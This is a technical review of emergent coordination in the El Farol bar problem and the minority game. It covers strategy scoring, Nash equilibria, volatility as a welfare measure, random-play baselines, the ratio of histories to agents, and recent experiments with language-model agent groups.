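# Emergent coordination without a central controller in populations of competing adaptive agents

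## Competing for a limited resource with nobody in charge

In emergent coordination, the separate choices of many agents produce an orderly use of a shared resource without anyone directing them. The agents can be drivers choosing between two roads, animals looking for food, or programs sending data through a network. Each does best where few others go, and each changes its behaviour in response to past results. The group sometimes ends up better off than if everyone had chosen at random, and sometimes much worse off. Much of what researchers know about this difference comes from two small models, the El Farol bar problem and the minority game. Economists and physicists developed the theory in the 1990s and 2000s, and researchers now run the same games with populations of language models.

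### The El Farol bar problem

El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that used to offer Irish music on Thursday nights. The economist W. Brian Arthur based a puzzle on it in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, a hundred people each decide whether to go. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 go and too crowded if more than 60 do. Arthur doesn't specify what happens at exactly 60, but the formal version in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) counts it as pleasant. The people cannot confer beforehand, and their only information is the attendance in past weeks.

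Suppose everyone forecasts attendance by the same method. If it predicts 40, all 100 people go, and if it predicts 80, nobody goes, so the forecast is badly wrong either way. A cleverer method has the same problem once everyone adopts it. By contrast, when drivers choose which side of the road to use, a belief they all share makes itself true. In games like El Farol, as Kets and Voorneveld (2007) put it in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, players have to "coordinate to differentiate", and any expectation they share makes this harder.

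Arthur concluded that there is no correct forecast for a rational person to deduce. He argued that people in this position fall back on rules of thumb and keep the ones that have been working. To simulate this, he wrote down several dozen such rules, or predictors, and gave each of 100 agents a random handful (6, 12 or 23, say). If the last five attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, then "the same as last week" gives 35, "the same as two weeks ago" gives 22, "the same as five weeks ago" gives 76, and "the mirror image of last week around 50" gives 65. An agent relying on 35 or 22 goes to the bar, and one relying on 76 or 65 stays at home. Every agent tracks the accuracy of all its predictors, used or not, and acts on whichever is currently the most accurate. The simulation is deterministic once the predictors have been handed out.

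Average attendance always converged to 60. On average, about 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and about 60% forecast fewer, although the particular predictors in each group kept changing. Regular cycles did not last, because agents who noticed that the bar filled up every third week stayed away that week. Arthur explains the convergence informally and says that making the explanation exact looks hard. If 70% of the predictors in use forecast a crowd for a long while, only 30 people would come. Predictors that forecast about 30 would then become more accurate, more agents would act on them, and attendance would rise again.

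This result is easy to overinterpret, because an average of 60 is compatible with 30 people one week and 90 the next. In *Shedding light on El Farol*, Challet, Marsili and Ottino go further and call the convergence of the average trivial. If agents draw their predictors at random from all possible ones, they will attend about 60% of the time whatever they learn, and agents with no intelligence can produce the same average. In their view, the problem that needs explaining is whether agents can shrink the swings around 60.

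The early evidence on that point was discouraging. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered* (1999), Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline let each agent improve its predictors instead of keeping a fixed set. Each predictor was a weighted sum of up to ten past attendances. Before each week's decision, every agent put its ten predictors through ten generations of random variation, keeping those that best fitted the previous 12 weeks. Over 300 runs, attendance averaged 56.3 after the early oscillations had passed, and no run settled down at 60. The standard deviation in a typical run was 17.6, compared with about 4.9 if each of the 100 people went with probability 0.6. More intelligent predictors apparently did change Arthur's results qualitatively, which he had written would surprise him.

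The two simulations give agents different predictors, and that difference seems to matter a great deal. Arthur's paper gives examples of predictors but no full list, so we can't know exactly which ones his agents could choose from. He also scores predictors by how close their forecasts are to the actual attendance, which can favor a predictor that leads to the wrong decision. If 59 people turn up, a forecast of 61 is much more accurate than a forecast of 5, but the agent who believed 5 went and enjoyed the evening, while the agent who believed 61 stayed home unnecessarily. Challet and colleagues therefore score a predictor by the decision it leads to, regardless of how close its number was, so it no longer needs to forecast a number.

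### The rules of the minority game

In 1997 the physicists Challet and Zhang published a precisely defined version of the problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. Each of N agents chooses one of two sides, +1 or −1, and N is odd so that there is always a minority. The agents on the less crowded side win a point each and the others get nothing. The sum of all the choices is the net vote, A. If A is positive, more agents chose +1, so −1 wins.

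After each round the agents learn which side won, but not by how much. The public history is the list of the last m winning sides, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a fixed table with one choice, +1 or −1, for each possible history. Since each of the 2^m rows can take either value, there are 2^(2^m) different strategies: 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3, and more than four billion for m = 5. Before play begins, each agent draws s strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game.

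Learning consists entirely of choosing among these s tables. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, set out the procedure. Every strategy starts with a score of zero. In each round the agent looks up the current history in its highest-scoring strategy and makes the choice it finds there, tossing a coin if two strategies are level. When the winning side is known, the agent adds a point to each of its strategies that would have picked that side and takes a point from each that would not. It does this for all s strategies, including those it left unused. In symbols, if a strategy gives the choice a for the current history, its score U changes by

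U(next round) = U(this round) − sign(a × A),

where the minus sign expresses the minority rule: a choice opposite in sign to the net vote is a winning one. Challet and Zhang's original paper adds points for correct choices and says nothing of deductions, but this does not alter the ranking of an agent's strategies.

The minority game lowers El Farol's attendance limit from 60% to just under half and makes the two sides interchangeable, so staying at home on a crowded night counts as a win. Agents no longer see the attendance figures and learn only whether the bar was too full.

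### Three rounds by hand

As an example, the table lists the ten strategies of five agents with m = 2 and s = 2, where + stands for side +1 and − for side −1. A history of −+ means that −1 won the round before last and +1 won the last round. The three columns on the right give the running scores.

| Strategy | After −− | After −+ | After +− | After ++ | Score, round 1 | Score, round 2 | Score, round 3 |
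|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | + | + | − | − | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 1b | − | − | − | + | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2a | − | + | − | + | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 2b | + | − | + | + | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 3a | + | + | + | − | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3b | − | + | + | + | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4a | + | − | − | + | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4b | + | + | − | + | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 5a | + | − | − | − | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5b | − | − | − | − | +1 | 0 | −1 |

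The game starts from the history −+. All scores are zero, so each agent tosses a coin to choose between its two strategies. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 4 pick 1a, 2a and 4a. The toss makes no difference for agents 3 and 5, because each agent's two strategies give the same action after this history.

| Round | History | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Net vote A | Winning side | Winners |
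|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −+ | + | + | + | − | − | +1 | − | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | +− | − | + | + | − | − | −1 | + | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | −+ | − | − | + | − | − | −3 | + | 3 |

In round 1, three agents choose + and two choose −, so − wins. All five strategies with a − in the "after −+" column gain a point, and the other five lose one. Agents 1 and 2 each have an unused strategy that now scores higher than the one they played, so they switch to 1b and 2b.

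The history for round 2 is +−. Agents 2 and 3 choose +, the other three choose −, and + wins. Again there are two winners, the most possible with five agents.

The last two winners are now − and +, so round 3 begins with the same history as round 1. Last time − won after this history, and the scores include that result. Agents 1 and 2 keep using 1b and 2b, which both give −. Agents 4 and 5 also choose −, so only agent 3 wins. The four losing agents each followed a record of past success, but those records failed as a guide because all four acted on them at once. The same thing happens in the bar problem, although here no two agents hold the same strategy. After the round, agent 1's two strategies have equal scores, as do agent 4's, so each of these agents will again toss a coin the next time its strategies disagree.

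Larger games do not always have this result. When Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 agents with memories of 6, 8 and 10 rounds, the number on each side fluctuated around half. The fluctuations became smaller as the memory grew, so more agents won per round. The agents are as selfish as before and know nothing about one another, so something about how they switch strategies must be spreading them out. Switching can spread agents out or herd them together, depending on the ratio of possible histories to agents.

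### What equilibrium can and cannot settle

A different approach, from game theory, is to look for the outcomes where play could settle. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own choice, or its own probabilities of choosing. The minority game has a great many Nash equilibria.

Some equilibria involve no randomness. Kets (2007) reports in *The minority game* that with 2k + 1 agents, a set of definite choices is an equilibrium exactly when k agents are on one side and k + 1 on the other. No agent can gain by moving alone, because a winner would join the majority and a loser would turn the other side into the majority. With five agents, the equilibrium split is two against three, which occurs in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of choices. In each of these, two agents get a point and three get nothing, and the same three lose every round if the agents keep repeating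 their choices.

In the only equilibrium where all the agents behave alike, each picks either side with probability one half. Suppose four of five agents toss coins. The fifth wins on +1 if at most one of the others is there, which has probability 5/16, and by symmetry its chance on −1 is the same, so it has no reason to prefer either side. This equilibrium is fair, but the five agents together expect only 5 × 5/16, or about 1.56, points per round, against 2 in the unequal equilibria. Kets and Voorneveld prove that there are also equilibria in which some agents are fixed and others randomize, for instance with two agents fixed on each side while the fifth chooses with any probability.

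Kets argues that the agents don't simply play one of the efficient equilibria because none of them stands out. The 20 splits differ only in who wins, and without talking beforehand, five identical agents can't decide which two should win. They could reason their way to the coin-tossing equilibrium, since it treats everybody the same. But an agent that outguesses the others would earn more than 5/16 per round, so each has a motive to look for patterns in the record. The learning rule in the minority game is one way to model that search.

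The coin also qualifies Arthur's argument, because a shared method defeats itself only if it tells everyone to do the same definite thing. The review *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (2013) gives the equilibrium of a single night at El Farol as going with probability 60/100, and 100 people can all adopt that rule without refuting it. The figure is only roughly right, and only if a crowded evening is about as bad as an uncrowded one is good. Other payoffs change it, sometimes by a lot. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) tests language models on El Farol with a limit of 70% of the agents. The payoff is 10 for going to an uncrowded bar, 1 for staying at home, and −2 for going to a crowded bar. An agent is indifferent between going and staying when it expects the bar to be uncrowded one time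 in four, because 10 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 1. So if these agents all randomised alike and were in equilibrium, they would find the bar overcrowded on three visits out of four. An equilibrium can therefore be poor for the group even though no agent wants to change what it does.

### No controller, and no sacrifice

A controller could easily solve the five-agent game by drawing up a rota in which a different pair takes the winning side each round, every agent wins twice in five rounds, and no point is wasted. The "no central controller" condition rules out this rota and anything else that tells a particular agent what to do, such as an instruction, an assigned turn or a reserved seat. Agents could still learn to take turns on their own, and that would count as a success.

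Even without a controller, the agents share a good deal of structure. The modeller fixes the number of agents, the payoffs and the length of the history, and every agent sees the same public record. Manuca, Li and colleagues stress in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* that this record is the only channel between the agents, so any coordination has to go through the list of past winners, and no agent knows in detail what another is doing. Some newer work relaxes this restriction. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), for instance, language-model agents can send each other messages. These agents still have no controller, but results from this richer setting do not automatically apply to agents who see only the record.

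Coordination is also distinct from cooperation, although the literature on these games often does not separate them. Coordination means that choices fit together, while cooperation, as a teaching text from the Cultural Evolution Society uses the term, means accepting a loss so that someone else receives a larger benefit. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by defecting.

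The minority game does not have that structure. In round 3 above, four agents chose − and one chose +. If any one of the four had moved, it would have won a point and agent 3 would have kept its own, so the group's total would have risen by the same point. At a split of three against two, a loser who moves gains nothing and leaves the number of winners unchanged. At no split can an agent raise the total by giving up a point of its own. Moro's introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, describes coordination among the agents as "contrary to their selfish intrinsic nature", which seems mistaken, or at least loosely put. The obstacle in round 3 was that the four agents had no way of knowing which one of them should move.

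Coordination is harder to separate from cooperation in El Farol. With the payoffs in the language-model test, randomising agents would earn more if they all went to the bar somewhat less often than in equilibrium. Each agent could then earn more by going more often, because the bar would usually have room. Holding back anyway is cooperation in the strict sense, and an agent that only gets better at predicting attendance has no reason to do it.

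## Measures of the common good and the random-play baseline

Showing that a group coordinates better than chance requires a measure of how well the group is doing. In the minority game, the natural measure is the number of winners in each round. Physicists mostly use a related measure, volatility, which is the average of the squared net vote A² divided by the number of agents N. Lower volatility means the group is doing better.

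### Volatility as waste

The reason for squaring the net vote, A, is easier to see with a linear payoff than under the original rule, which gives a winner one point whether the split was close or lopsided. With a linear payoff, an agent that makes the choice a (+1 or −1) receives −a × A, so winners gain more, and losers lose more, the more uneven the split. Since the choices add up to A, the payoffs add up to −A², which is the group's net loss in each round. Suppose that 60 of 101 agents choose +1 and 41 choose −1, so that A is 19. The 41 winners gain 19 each and the 60 losers lose 19 each, for a total of 779 − 1,140 = −361, or −19². Challet's *Competition between adaptive agents* describes the average of this loss as a measure of "payoff wastage".

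Random play gives a volatility of exactly 1. Each agent's choice is then a fair coin flip between +1 and −1, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The variances of independent choices add up, so A² averages N, and dividing by N gives 1. At the best possible split, A² is 1 and the volatility is 1/N. If everyone chooses the same side, A² is N² and the volatility is N.

A round has (N − |A|)/2 winners, where |A| is the difference between the numbers of agents on the two sides. With 101 agents tossing coins, |A| averages about 8.0, so about 46.5 agents win, which is 93% of the maximum of 50. Perfect coordination would add 3.5 winners per round, while perfect herding would remove all 46.5. The possible relative gain is smaller in larger groups, since 10,001 agents tossing coins would average about 99% of the maximum. In such groups, failed coordination can therefore reduce the number of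 winners far more than successful coordination can increase it.

Papers plot different quantities as volatility, so their values for the same behaviour can differ by a factor of four. Manuca and colleagues count the agents on one side, while this report uses the net vote. When an agent switches sides, the head count changes by 1 and the net vote by 2, so the variance under random play is N/4 for the head count and N for the net vote. They also plot the standard deviation instead of the variance. For 101 agents playing randomly, it is about 5 for the head count and about 10 for the net vote.

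Moro, among others, defines volatility using the variance of A, meaning its spread around its own average, rather than the average of A². The two definitions agree when A averages zero, as it roughly does in the standard game. They would give very different results if the same 80 of 101 agents chose +1 in every round. A would always be 59, so its variance would be zero, but the average of A² divided by N would be about 34.

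### What it takes to beat random play

Volatility also has an exact expression in terms of pairs of agents. Multiplying out A² gives every agent's choice times itself, which is always 1, plus every agent's choice times every other agent's choice. There are N terms of the first kind and N(N − 1) of the second. Writing c for the average product of two different agents' choices, over all pairs and all rounds, and dividing by N gives

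volatility = 1 + (N − 1) × c.

The product is +1 when two agents choose the same side and −1 when they choose opposite sides. Agents therefore beat random play only when c is negative, which means that two agents picked at random are on opposite sides more often than on the same side.

On average, pairs of agents cannot be on opposite sides much more often than on the same side. If agent 1 opposes both agent 2 and agent 3, then 2 and 3 are on the same side. Because the volatility of an odd group is never below 1/N, the average product over all pairs, c, is never below −1/N, or about −0.0099 for 101 agents. A small positive c matters just as much, since a value of +0.01 doubles the waste. It would take about 10,000 rounds of watching one pair for the chance error in its average product to fall to 0.01. Volatility reveals an effect this small because it pools all 5,050 pairs.

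Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, write the same identity in terms of correlations and apply it to minority games among eleven language-model agents. Eleven copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average correlation of 0.16, which implies a volatility of 2.6, and they measured 2.59. Eleven copies of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each with a private random number in its prompt, had an average correlation of −0.03 and a volatility of 0.67. Each figure comes from only two or three runs of 50 scored rounds, so the agreement mainly illustrates the arithmetic.

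A group can reach a negative c in two ways. The average product of two agents' choices equals the product of their average choices plus their covariance, which is the extent to which they depart from those averages together. Fixed opposite roles make the product of the averages negative. If 50 agents always choose +1 and 51 always choose −1, the volatility is at its minimum even though no agent responds to anything. Milder leanings also lower volatility, to about 0.36 if half the agents choose +1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, all independently. Whitehead's *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* (2008) predicts roles of this kind for the bar, with one group that always goes and another that almost never does.

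The other way is for choices to offset each other from round to round, as in the rota for five agents in which every agent takes its turn on the winning side. No agent favours either side in the long run, and all the coordination lies in the covariance. Savit, Manuca and Riolo point to this kind of dependence in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses* (1997). They write that the probability that a set of agents makes particular choices is no longer the product of the individual probabilities, because each agent's strategies compete with one another.

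Correlations alone cannot reveal fixed roles, because the correlation is undefined for an agent that never changes its choice. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) builds a diversity score from correlations and sets the undefined ones to zero, so a perfect division into permanent roles would get the same score as independent coin-tossing. The score can also be high when the group does very badly. Three language-model agents prompted to be optimistic scored about 2.98 out of a possible 3, while together asking for more than the resource could supply in 89% of rounds. All three asked almost every time, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, and the correlations reflected only the small variations around that habit. The average product would reflect the habit itself.

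### Better than which kind of chance?

Coin-tossing is only one of several baselines, and whether a group has beaten chance depends on which one is used. Another is the independent-choice benchmark, the group's best expected result when all agents choose independently with the same, optimal probability. A group that exceeds it must have divided into roles or made choices that depend on one another. Nash equilibrium is a third baseline, and full coordination, the best a controller could arrange, is the ceiling.

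In the minority game these benchmarks reduce to two. The best probability for all agents to share is one half, so the independent-choice benchmark is coin-tossing, which is also the equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. It has a volatility of 1. In the equilibria without randomness, the agents are fully coordinated and the volatility is 1/N. The outcomes of interest lie between these two values or above 1.

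The baselines differ in the El Farol game. The payoffs here are again those in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*: 10 for going to an uncrowded bar, −2 for going to a crowded one and 1 for staying at home. An attendance of exactly 70% already counts as crowded, so with ten agents there is room for six. The expected totals for the group are as follows.

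| Baseline | Chance that each agent goes | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium with identical agents | 0.71 | 10 |
| Average attendance equal to capacity | 0.60 | 29 |
| Coin flips | 0.50 | 40 |
| Independent-choice benchmark | 0.43 | 42 |
| Full coordination | six go, four stay | 64 |

The equilibrium ranks last because each agent expects a payoff of only 1, the same as staying home, so the ten together do no better than if the bar were closed. Economists call the ratio of the best total to the worst equilibrium total the price of anarchy, which is 6.4 here. Six agents at the bar and four at home is also an equilibrium, since a seventh visitor would get −2 instead of the 1 from staying home. Knowing only that a group is playing an equilibrium therefore tells us almost nothing about how well it is doing.

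A group that earned 35 in this game would beat the equilibrium and agents who match their average attendance to the capacity, but it would lose to ten people who each toss a fair coin. Mori and Johnson use the capacity-matching probability as their baseline. They defend it as a reference point for systems where overload is dangerous, and they note that other aims call for other probabilities. For a group that aims to maximize total payoff, the independent-choice benchmark seems the fairer test, because a group could beat fair coin flips here just by using a better-weighted coin, and few people would call that coordination.

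### Average attendance is weak evidence

Arthur's average attendance of 60 would also occur without coordination. If 100 people each decide independently to go with probability 0.6, their attendance averages 60, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9, and they overfill the bar on nearly half of all nights.

Challet and colleagues call Arthur's convergence trivial because a forecast can take any of 101 values, from 0 to 100, and about 60 of them lead to a visit. An agent that follows almost any randomly filled-in predictor therefore goes to the bar about 60% of the time, and learning to prefer another predictor barely changes how often it goes.

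They then measure waste as the average squared distance between attendance and capacity. This equals the variance of attendance plus the square of any gap between average attendance and capacity, so it accounts for both fluctuations and a wrong average. In their simulations, the bar has 60 seats, the strategies have agents attend half the time, and the number of agents varies between runs. Agents see only whether the bar was too full in each of the last few weeks. With about 120 agents, average attendance matches capacity. But when agents have a memory of two weeks, attendance also fluctuates most at this population size, and adaptive agents leave more people dissatisfied than agents who attend at random. Average attendance alone is therefore a misleading measure of success. A longer memory improves the results.

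Calling it "trivial" for average attendance to match the capacity may still go a little too far, because the argument needs unbiased predictors, and simulated agents with other predictors or learning rules often miss the capacity. In *El Farol Revisited*, Luş, Aydın and colleagues gave agents a pool of 76 predictors and had them drop a predictor at random whenever it led to a wrong decision. Average attendance equalled the capacity only when the capacity was half the population. It was too high for smaller bars and too low for larger ones. *Algorithm stickiness and the memory extent delimit the rationality of El Farol* refers to an analytical result that places the average between half the population and the capacity. For Arthur's bar, that range is 50 to 60, which includes the average of 56.3 that Fogel and colleagues found. Cohen and Restrepo (2023), in *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance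 Dynamics in the El Farol Bar*, discuss cases in which attendance is always too high or always too low, depending on how agents choose among their strategies. Independent agents can therefore match the capacity on average, though adaptive agents are not guaranteed to, but independent agents cannot achieve a volatility below 1.

In a 2004 analysis of Arthur's simulation, Zambrano shows that the agents' method of inference leads to a distribution of attendance like that of the game's mixed-strategy equilibria, in which people choose at random with fixed probabilities. He takes this to explain why attendance looks random although the simulation is deterministic. If that is right, Arthur's agents reproduced the random baseline but did not improve on it.

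### When measures disagree

Engineers who run a shared resource usually care about something more specific than volatility. One common measure is the overload rate, the share of rounds in which demand exceeds capacity. It is a poor sole target because it is zero if nobody ever uses the resource. Also measuring the share of capacity in use guards against this, but the choice between measures can still reverse a ranking.

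Mori and Johnson work through a case with three agents and a resource that can serve one of them. An agent wins if it asks for the resource and there is no overload, or if it holds back and there is an overload. The table compares two probabilities of asking when all agents choose independently.

| Chance of asking | Overload | Exactly one asks | Nobody asks | Average number of winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
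| 1/3 | 26% | 44% | 30% | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 |

Asking half the time produces more winners, and no other common probability produces a higher number. But it overloads the resource much more often, and the resource properly serves someone in a smaller share of rounds. These measures conflict because the payoff rule gives an agent a point for sitting out an overload, even though the agent has received nothing.

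The same rule explains two results in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026). Seven small language models competed for a resource with room for one. In one version of the experiment, the agents that tended to act on their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time, while the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson describes this as individual success alongside collective failure. But an agent that asks for the resource can win only in the 8.5% of rounds without an overload, so these agents must have won by holding back in at least three quarters of all rounds. If they were medical monitors sharing a radio channel, one of Johnson's own examples, the successful ones would hardly ever transmit. The overload rate is more informative because it can be compared with random play, in which seven agents asking independently with probability 1/7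 would overload the channel in about 26% of rounds.

Squared distance from capacity can also mislead, because it is the same for a shortfall and an excess of equal size. With ten agents and the bar payoffs above, attendances of five and seven are both one away from the ideal six, but the group earns 55 in total when five attend and loses 11 when seven do. Even an attendance of three, whose squared distance from six is nine times that of seven, would earn the group 37. Volatility and related measures are therefore a poor guide to welfare where overload reduces payoffs much more than idle capacity does.

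On roads, volatility can be an excellent measure of the common good. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tell language-model drivers that a trip on either of two identical roads takes about 20 minutes when the road is nearly empty, 60 when it carries half the traffic, and 100 when it carries almost everyone. If the time rises linearly between these points, the average trip takes 60 + 40 × (A/N)² minutes, where A is again the difference between the numbers on the two roads. Ranking outcomes by average travel time then gives exactly the same order as ranking them by volatility. For 101 drivers, coin-tossing adds about 24 seconds to the average trip compared with a perfectly even split, and complete herding adds 40 minutes.

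An average doesn't show which agents do worse, which may matter a lot when people and AI agents share the roads. Volatility has the same limitation. In the five-agent minority game it is 1/5, the best possible, whether the same two agents win every round or all five take turns. Coin-tossing has a worse volatility, 1, but a measure of inequality would rank it above having the same two winners every round. To measure these differences between agents, Mori and Johnson also record the spread of successes across agents and the longest stretch each agent goes without one. The longest stretch is useful for equipment that can't go long without the resource, however good its average.

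### Looking for coordination in the behaviour itself

All the measures so far are based on a group's results, but agents can depend on one another completely without this showing in the results. Suppose agents 1 and 2 toss coins, and agent 3 plays +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Anyone who knows two of the choices can then work out the third. But any two of the agents agree exactly half the time, so the average product is zero and the volatility is 1. The average number of winners is also the same as with three independent coins.

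Information theory has tools for finding this kind of dependence. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, neither agent 1's choice nor agent 2's carries any information about agent 3's on its own, but together they determine it. Information that two sources provide only jointly is called synergy, and information that either would provide alone is called redundancy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) separates information into these components to test whether a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals.

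The task is a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues first used with people. Each agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the proposals must add up to a hidden target. Agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Unlike drivers or bar-goers, they all want the same outcome, but they face a similar difficulty. With ten agents and a target of 127, agents that all search in the same way will eventually alternate between all guessing 12, for a total of 120, and all guessing 13, for a total of 130. To succeed, seven of them have to guess 13 and three have to guess 12, but nobody can tell each agent which number to choose.

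Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the midpoint of the remaining range. The second also gave each agent a different persona in the form of a short biography. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and adjust guesses to complement the group. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind prompt, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

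Riedl expressed each guess as a deviation from an equal share of the target and sorted the deviations into high and low. One test measures the synergy between two agents, which is how much their current guesses jointly reveal about their next pair of guesses, beyond what either reveals alone. Another compares how well the group's total error predicts its own next value with the sum of what the individual agents predict about it. A third measures how much each set of three agents jointly reveals about the group's next error and checks whether all three reveal more than the best two of them.

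Short records can produce apparent synergy by chance, so the findings depend heavily on the controls. Riedl compared the measurements with shuffled data. Swapping guesses among the agents within a round keeps the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Shifting the agents' records in time keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between them. Another control used simulated agents that search mechanically and ignore one another. Such groups succeed only when the target is divisible by the number of agents.

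Some synergy appeared under all three prompts, but the evidence is uneven. Pairwise synergy was significant in 37% of groups with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the theory-of-mind prompt. On the test that uses the group's total error, only about 3.5% of groups were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance should produce, so the positive finding there relies on pooling results across groups. Which prompts show synergy also depends on the control. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels and measured pairwise synergy against the mechanical searchers, only the theory-of-mind groups passed. When Riedl instead removed a straight-line trend over time, they were the only groups to fail. Riedl reasonably prefers the first comparison because it rules out agents that merely follow the feedback independently, but the result is too sensitive to the method to be secure yet.

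The differences in alignment between the prompts are clearer. Three agents' guesses carried significant information about the group's next error only with the theory-of-mind prompt. A third agent added almost no information to the best pair, which suggests that the agents were adjusting to the shared feedback and had not developed an elaborate division of labour. Stable differences between agents were also most common with the theory-of-mind prompt and least common with the plain one. The choice of personas in a group made no detectable difference.

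None of this reliably led to success. GPT-4.1 groups solved the task about equally often under all three prompts. Riedl finds that synergy and redundancy together predict success, though neither does alone. The theory-of-mind prompt may also help indirectly by raising synergy, but the estimate of this effect just misses the usual threshold for significance. Among the other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 60% of groups with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% with the theory-of-mind prompt. For Qwen3 the figures were 51%, 71% and 58%. The small Llama 3.1 8B did worst with the theory-of-mind prompt, at 5.5%. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-4.1 groups of 3 to 15 agents, simply raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half.

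## How the ratio of information to agents decides the outcome

Whether a minority-game group does better or worse than random play depends mainly on alpha, the number of possible public histories divided by the number of agents (2^m/N). When alpha is small, the agents herd and volatility is far above 1, its value under random play. Volatility is lowest when alpha is roughly a third to a half. When alpha is large, the agents do about as well as if they chose at random.

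### The volatility curve

Savit, Manuca and Riolo report this pattern in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. In their main simulations, 101 agents each had two randomly drawn strategies. They ran 32 games of 10,000 rounds for each memory length m, drawing new strategies for each game. The games have to be long because agents need time to adjust to one another. In follow-up work, Manuca and colleagues typically measured only the last 20% to 30% of each run.

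With very short memories, volatility was far above 1. It was below 1 at m = 5, reached its lowest value at m = 6, and then rose slowly back towards 1. Below m = 6, games with the same settings also gave widely different results, depending on which strategies the agents happened to draw. From m = 6 onwards, the 32 results were much closer together.

As a control, Manuca and colleagues gave each agent only one strategy, so it always responded to a given history in the same way and could not adapt. Volatility scattered around 1, with no peak at short memories and only a slight bias towards lower values. The curve therefore appears only when agents can switch between strategies, since random tables and the minority rule alone do not produce it.

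The number of agents matters as much as their memory. Volatility grew in proportion to N when m was fixed at 3, but did not depend on N when m was fixed at 16. When Savit and colleagues plotted volatility against alpha for groups of 11, 25, 101 and 1,001 agents, all the points fell close to a single curve. For example, 25 agents with m = 3 and 101 agents with m = 5 both have an alpha of 0.32, so their volatility should be about the same. Each time the group doubles in size, the agents need one more round of memory to keep alpha constant.

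This also explains why a longer memory reduced the fluctuations in Challet and Zhang's simulations of 1,001 agents. Alpha was 0.06, 0.26 and 1.02 for their three memory lengths, so the longer memories took the group out of the herding regime.

As alpha increases, a group starts to beat random play before it reaches its best performance. D'Hulst and Rodgers, in *Percolation and depinning transitions in cut-and-paste models of adaptation*, put the crossing point at about 0.21 for agents with two strategies. For 101 agents, that is about 21 histories, between m = 4 (16 histories) and m = 5 (32 histories). Volatility keeps falling beyond this point and reaches its minimum at an alpha of 0.3374, according to the review *Econophysics* (2009).

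The position of the minimum is not certain to four decimal places. Because m is normally a whole number, alpha for 101 agents jumps from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6. Savit and colleagues first estimated the minimum at about 0.5, and Moro gives the same figure. To test values of alpha in between, Manuca and colleagues merged some pairs of histories that differ only in their oldest entry, so that a strategy could have, for instance, 11 rows instead of 8 or 16. For 101 agents, they found a broad minimum at alphas of about 0.36 to 0.51, but after trying several group sizes they settled on 0.35.

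D'Hulst and Rodgers, by contrast, place the minimum at 0.45. They use 0.34 for the point where a different property changes, namely whether the same side tends to keep winning after a given history. That change is closely connected with how predictable the winner is, and it need not occur exactly where volatility is lowest. The finer simulations also suggest that the change from herding to coordination is gradual for 101 agents. For m between about 4.8 and 5.5, some games had the widely scattered volatility typical of herding, while others with the same settings had volatility in the narrow band typical of coordination.

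### Why agents herd when alpha is small

When there are many more agents than histories, too many of them respond to the same win. Savit and colleagues follow what happens after one history in a large group of agents with two strategies each. The table applies their argument to 101 agents.

| Occurrence of the history | Strategies with an advantage | Approximate split | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
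| First | none | 51 to 50 | + (for example) |
| Second | those that give + | 76 on +, 25 on − | − |
| Third | none | 51 to 50 | either |
| Fourth | those that give the last winner | 76 to 25 | the opposite of the last winner |

The first time a given history occurs, agents split about evenly. If + wins, every strategy that gives + after this history gains a point on an otherwise identical strategy that gives −. The second time, an agent chooses + if at least one of its two strategies gives +, which is true of about three agents in four. They overcrowd the + side, so − wins and the strategies that give − catch up. The scores are level again by the third occurrence, and the cycle starts over.

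In a round with 76 agents on one side and 25 on the other, the net vote is 51, and A²/N is about 26. These rounds alternate with near-even ones, so volatility would average about 13. That is an upper limit because it assumes that this one history decides which strategy every agent prefers, but the other histories also affect the scores. The rounds alternate separately for each history, and a given history typically returns only after about 2^m rounds, so lopsided rounds come in bursts in the game as a whole.

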